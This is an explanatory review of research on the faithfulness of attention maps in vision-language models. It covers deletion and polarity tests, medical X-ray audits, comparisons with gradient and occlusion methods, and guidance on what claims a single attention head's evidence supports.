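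Attention heads can affect a model's average accuracy without changing its answer to a particular question. When Wang and colleagues removed ten heads that helped LLaVA with colour questions, the model lost about 26 correct answers, net, out of 1,500. Most of the answers would have been the same without those heads. If a researcher used one of the heads' attention maps to explain all 1,500 answers, the experiment would support that explanation for only a few. The researcher can check a particular answer by repeating the intervention on that question, which takes one more run of the model.

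In 2019, researchers who study text models argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace showed that large weights often don't fall on the words that matter most to a prediction, and that very different weights can produce the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each input, without showing that a trained model would use them. They also argued that an explanation need not be unique, and that attention can be faithful in some cases. Both papers mainly studied small recurrent networks with a single layer of attention, so neither result applies directly to one of the hundreds of heads in a transformer.

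### When a highlighted region counts against the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so a map can't distinguish an object that supports the answer from one that opposes it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, call this the problem of polarity. Their test takes the word or image region with the largest weight, removes it, and measures the change in the model's confidence:

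$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

Here *x* is the whole input, *x*\* is the part with the largest weight, ŷ is the model's original answer and *f* is its confidence in that answer. If ΔC is positive, removing *x*\* lowered the confidence, so *x*\* supported the answer. If ΔC is negative, *x*\* counted against the answer, and the attention map fails the test for that case.

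In an invented example, a train has a blue body and red doors. The model answers "yes" to "Is the train blue?" with 0.70 confidence, and the highest attention weight is on the doors. Removing the doors raises the confidence to 0.85, so ΔC is −0.15. A heatmap would make the doors look like the reason for "yes", although they lowered the model's confidence in that answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues removed each part in three ways (deleting it, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a blank) and averaged the results. They did this because a model may react oddly to an input unlike anything in its training. On VQA-v2, they compared raw attention with versions that also use the gradient, which measures how the confidence would change if a weight rose slightly and can be negative:

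| Explanation | Share of cases that fail the test |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 27% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 6% |

They conclude that an explanation must be able to express polarity. That is probably right, but the size of the gradient, which has no sign, helped about as much as the sign alone. Part of the improvement must therefore come from choosing a more important part of the input.

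The gradient helped much less in transformers. For LXMERT and VisualBERT, which both take detected objects as input, raw attention failed in 45.4% of cases on average over VQA-v2 and GQA, hardly better than random weights at 46.8%. Multiplying by the gradient reduced failures to 28.7%. The best method, which combines weights and gradients from all layers, still failed in 21.2% of cases.

In these two models, the parts of the input with the most raw attention tended to support the answer as a group, even though the single part with the largest weight often didn't. When Liu, Li and colleagues removed the most heavily weighted 5% to 50% of the input, confidence fell by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.028 for random weights. The test also ignores the size of a change, so a rise in confidence from 0.900 to 0.901 counts as a failure just as a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 does.

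The figures use raw attention from the last layer as a whole, so they don't describe any single head. To test a colour head, a researcher can slightly lower its weight between "blue" and the train and see whether the margin of "yes" over "no" falls. The answer "no" needs particular care because the head may contribute to it through a low weight, and a heatmap would then show nothing at the place that mattered.

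### Sharp maps, correct regions and wrong answers

People also use attention maps to judge whether an answer is correct. This differs from explaining the answer, because a faithful map of a wrong answer should show what went wrong.

The largest direct test appears in two papers from one group, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) and *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The papers share their data and main figures, so they count as one piece of evidence. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged the attention to the image over all heads and all words of the answer. They then measured how sharp the averaged attention was by its entropy, which is low when a few patches hold most of the weight, and by the number of separate clusters among the patches with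 the most weight.

Neither entropy nor the number of clusters predicted whether the answer was correct. Over 3,090 cases, their correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, respectively, and the confidence intervals exclude correlations beyond about 0.05 in either direction. The cases were 1,000 yes/no questions about objects from POPE, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 questions about counts and positions.

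A correlation near zero can hide opposite patterns, and Mann and colleagues give examples of both. PaliGemma's attention was concentrated on a dog when it wrongly answered "no" to "Is the dog wearing a collar?". Scattered attention often went with correct answers to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. Sharpness might therefore be somewhat informative within one type of question. A classifier trained on LLaVA's attention from all 32 layers predicted correctness on POPE with an AUC of 0.725 (0.5 is chance), while one trained on the hidden states of a single layer reached 0.956. So attention contains some information about correctness, but much less than the hidden states do.

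Sharpness doesn't measure whether the attention was in the right place. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, examined this with a dataset in which people had marked the part of each picture that contains the evidence for the answer. They averaged attention across the heads in each layer and compared the attention to tokens inside and outside the marked area, separately for correct and incorrect answers. In the deeper layers of several VLM families, the marked area received much more attention than the area outside it, even when the answer was wrong. They plot this result without giving the figures in the text, but it agrees with what Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues found for questions about writing in photographs.

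They then used the maps to improve the models' answers. For each model, they chose the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked areas on a small set of examples. On new questions, they darkened the parts of the picture where those layers' attention was low and asked the model again. Across eight models and four datasets about reading text in images, exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 points. Four models used maps from Qwen2.5-VL because extracting their own attention caused memory problems. The other four used their own maps and gained about 5.5 points on average, so borrowed maps can't account for the improvement.

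These results suggest that models often attend to the relevant evidence but make an error later. If a model answers "no" to "Is the train blue?" while attending to a blue train, the map may correctly show where the model attended, but it can't show why the answer was wrong.

### Removing what the map highlights

Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 points for PaliGemma, and they conclude that attention is causally necessary. But they report no comparison with hiding a random 30% of patches. Hiding nearly a third of a picture could easily lower accuracy wherever the patches are, so the result is weak evidence that the attended patches mattered more than others.

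*AnswerMap* (2026) includes this control. Its authors took questions that Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly, divided each picture into 64 cells, turned the eight most highly weighted cells grey, and asked again. The figures are the percentage of answers that changed:

| Cells removed according to | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
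| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Attention combined with gradients | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| The AnswerMap method | 53.4% | 22.4% |

On TextVQA, the cells with the most attention mattered about twice as much as random ones. On GQA, which supplied the training questions for the model in the train comparison, they mattered no more than random ones. The method *AnswerMap* is named for shows the model one strip of the picture at a time and asks whether it contains what the question is about. *AnswerMap* compares its own method with rivals, but the much older technique of covering one cell at a time also did far better than attention.

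Raw attention had a disadvantage here because the authors left the attention sinks in. They note that much of the weight falls on sinks, so the deleted cells would often have been patches the model doesn't need. They also chose the best layer by how well it located described objects, not by its effect on answers. The result is good evidence against using a layer's raw map as an explanation, but the map from a selected head with its sinks removed could do better.

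### An audit of medical models

A misleading map has more serious consequences in medicine. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested heatmaps from VLMs that answer questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a certain disease is visible. They examined the original MedGemma-4B, two fine-tuned versions of it, the radiology model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. They made the main maps by averaging the last text token's attention over the heads.

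Two of their three tests concern plausibility. On 637 X-rays, they compared attention inside boxes drawn by radiologists with attention inside boxes placed elsewhere. For the original MedGemma, the radiologists' boxes scored 0.037 and the misplaced ones between 0.042 and 0.052, so attention was slightly higher in the wrong places. On 643 other X-rays, they measured how much of each heatmap's weight fell inside the radiologists' exact outlines, and no VLM method put more than 22% there.

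The third test concerns faithfulness. They covered each patch of the X-ray in turn with a uniform grey, recorded how far the margin of the answer changed, and correlated these changes with the attention weights:

| Model | Correlation between attention and the effect of covering a patch |
|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 |
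| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

A faithful map would give a clearly positive correlation. LLaVA-RAD's correlation is positive but means little, because the model gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases. A map of the image can't explain an answer that doesn't depend on the image, so asking the question without the image is a sensible first check for any model.

On a second set of 300 questions, the three MedGemma versions had correlations between +0.053 and +0.061, so the negative correlations don't mean that attention reliably avoids the important patches. The more cautious reading is that a radiologist can learn almost nothing from attention about which patches affected the answer.

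Sadanandan and Behzadan used two ordinary image classifiers, trained on chest X-rays, to check that a good heatmap would pass their tests. Both classifiers' maps matched the radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did, but the contrast with the VLMs is weaker than they suggest. The map from one classifier, DenseNet, had 20.9% of its weight inside the outlines, about the same as the best VLM result of 21.4%. Its highest point was inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 42.9% for raw attention in the fully fine-tuned MedGemma. Sadanandan and Behzadan also state that the classifiers pass all three tests, but their occlusion results list only VLMs. The classifiers' maps came from gradients rather than attention, so even a clear success would have validated the tests but not attention maps.

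The audit does not settle what a colour head might do, because its maps average over heads and start from the last text token. Another experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B found that this token does not need to attend to the image directly. The attribute word's attention row could be more informative. The medical model CheXagent also shows that a poor heatmap and a poor answer are different problems. It doesn't expose the attention needed for a map, so the researchers covered the radiologist's box and compared the effect with covering a random area of the same size. Covering the box mattered no more than covering the random area on one dataset but far more on another, which shows that a model can base its answer on the right region even when no attention map is available.

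### Where attention-based maps do better

Deletion tests can give a good map a low score. When Ky and colleagues removed the area inside the human-drawn box for "Is there a tennis racket?", the model's confidence hardly changed, because the rest of the input was enough to support the answer. A map that highlighted exactly the right area would therefore have scored badly. They also ranked explanation methods by deleting parts of the image and again by deleting words, and found that the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06.

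Their alternative measures how much the highlighted words and patches matter in combination:

$$S = f_{\text{neither}} - f_{\text{words}} - f_{\text{patches}} + f_{\text{both}}$$

The subscripts show which of the highlighted parts remain in the input, and *f* is the model's confidence in its answer. *S* uses the same kind of subtraction as the interaction contrast. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 with both the words and the patches, 0.5 with only one of them, and 0.4 with neither. Then *S* is 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 0.3, which is positive because the words and patches together raise the confidence by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the confidence were 0.9 with either one alone, *S* would be −0.5. Ky and colleagues remove progressively larger shares of the input, then reverse the process by revealing parts of an empty input, and average the results.

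The study compared eight explanation methods with random maps on three VLMs and three datasets. The last column shows results adjusted for differences between models, datasets and individual questions.

| Method | Average score | Adjusted gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.073 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| TAM, built for VLMs | 0.081 | 0.008 |
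| LLaVA-CAM, built for VLMs | 0.081 | 0.008 |

AttnLRP traces the answer's score back through the network, including its attention layers, so it uses more than the attention weights. Rollout, which uses only those weights, did almost as well. Both clearly beat the two methods designed for VLMs. Ky and colleagues suspect that those two methods work more like object detectors. The differences are small, though, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.14 across cases, several times larger than any gain over random.

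This is the best recent result for attention-based maps, and it conflicts with the deletion results in *AnswerMap*, where rollout was little better than random on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. The results may differ partly because Ky and colleagues also score which words a method selects, while *AnswerMap* scores only image regions. Rollout could be good at identifying the words that need the image without being good at finding the right patches. Neither comparison includes a single head's map, so a researcher who wants to present one has to test it directly.

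### What people conclude from a map

Attention maps can help experts find a model's faults. In the user study of VisQA, six experts judged with 75% precision whether the model was exploiting a bias in its training data. That figure doesn't isolate the contribution of the maps, because VisQA also lets users change the question, compare runs and prune heads, and experts can often guess a bias from the question and answer alone. A comparison group using the same tool with shuffled maps would show how much the real maps add.

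Ordinary users see a finished map and can't test it. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA Models*, found that attention maps often misled users when they highlighted relevant regions but the answer was wrong, apparently because users took a sensible region as a sign of a sensible answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* suggests that this will happen often with current models, since they attend to the right evidence in many of the cases they get wrong. Ray and colleagues proposed a second map that marks the regions where the model is likely to make mistakes.

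An application that needs to tell users how far to trust an answer has better options than an attention map. Mann and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its replies, and counted how many replies agreed. Agreement correlated with correctness at 0.43, and when all ten replies agreed, the answer was correct 90.8% of the time. This method takes ten times as much computation and doesn't explain the answer, but it helps users judge how far to trust it, which is what they were using the map for.

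### Three statements about the train head

A researcher can describe the train head in three ways, depending on the evidence:

1. "In this picture, the blue train's box put more weight on the colour word when the question said 'blue' than when it said 'red'." This requires the two weights, from runs with the same boxes and with questions whose words line up. It describes one difference map and says nothing about other pictures or about the answer. Jaunet and colleagues' example supports it.

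2. "LV_1_0 links colour words to objects of the named colour." This requires a positive interaction contrast on pictures, colours and wordings that played no part in choosing the head, with a correction for the number of heads tested. The same boxes must also show no comparable effect for words such as "large".

3. "The match that LV_1_0 made between 'blue' and the train contributed to the answer 'yes'." This requires the evidence for the second statement and an intervention on this very question. Lowering the train's weight on "blue" should reduce the margin of "yes" over "no", while the same change to random heads in the layer should not. Raising the train's weight on "red" in the other run should move that answer towards "yes", and "Is there a train?" should keep its answer throughout. The researcher should write "contributed to" rather than "explains" unless further tests show that no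 other route supplied the colour.
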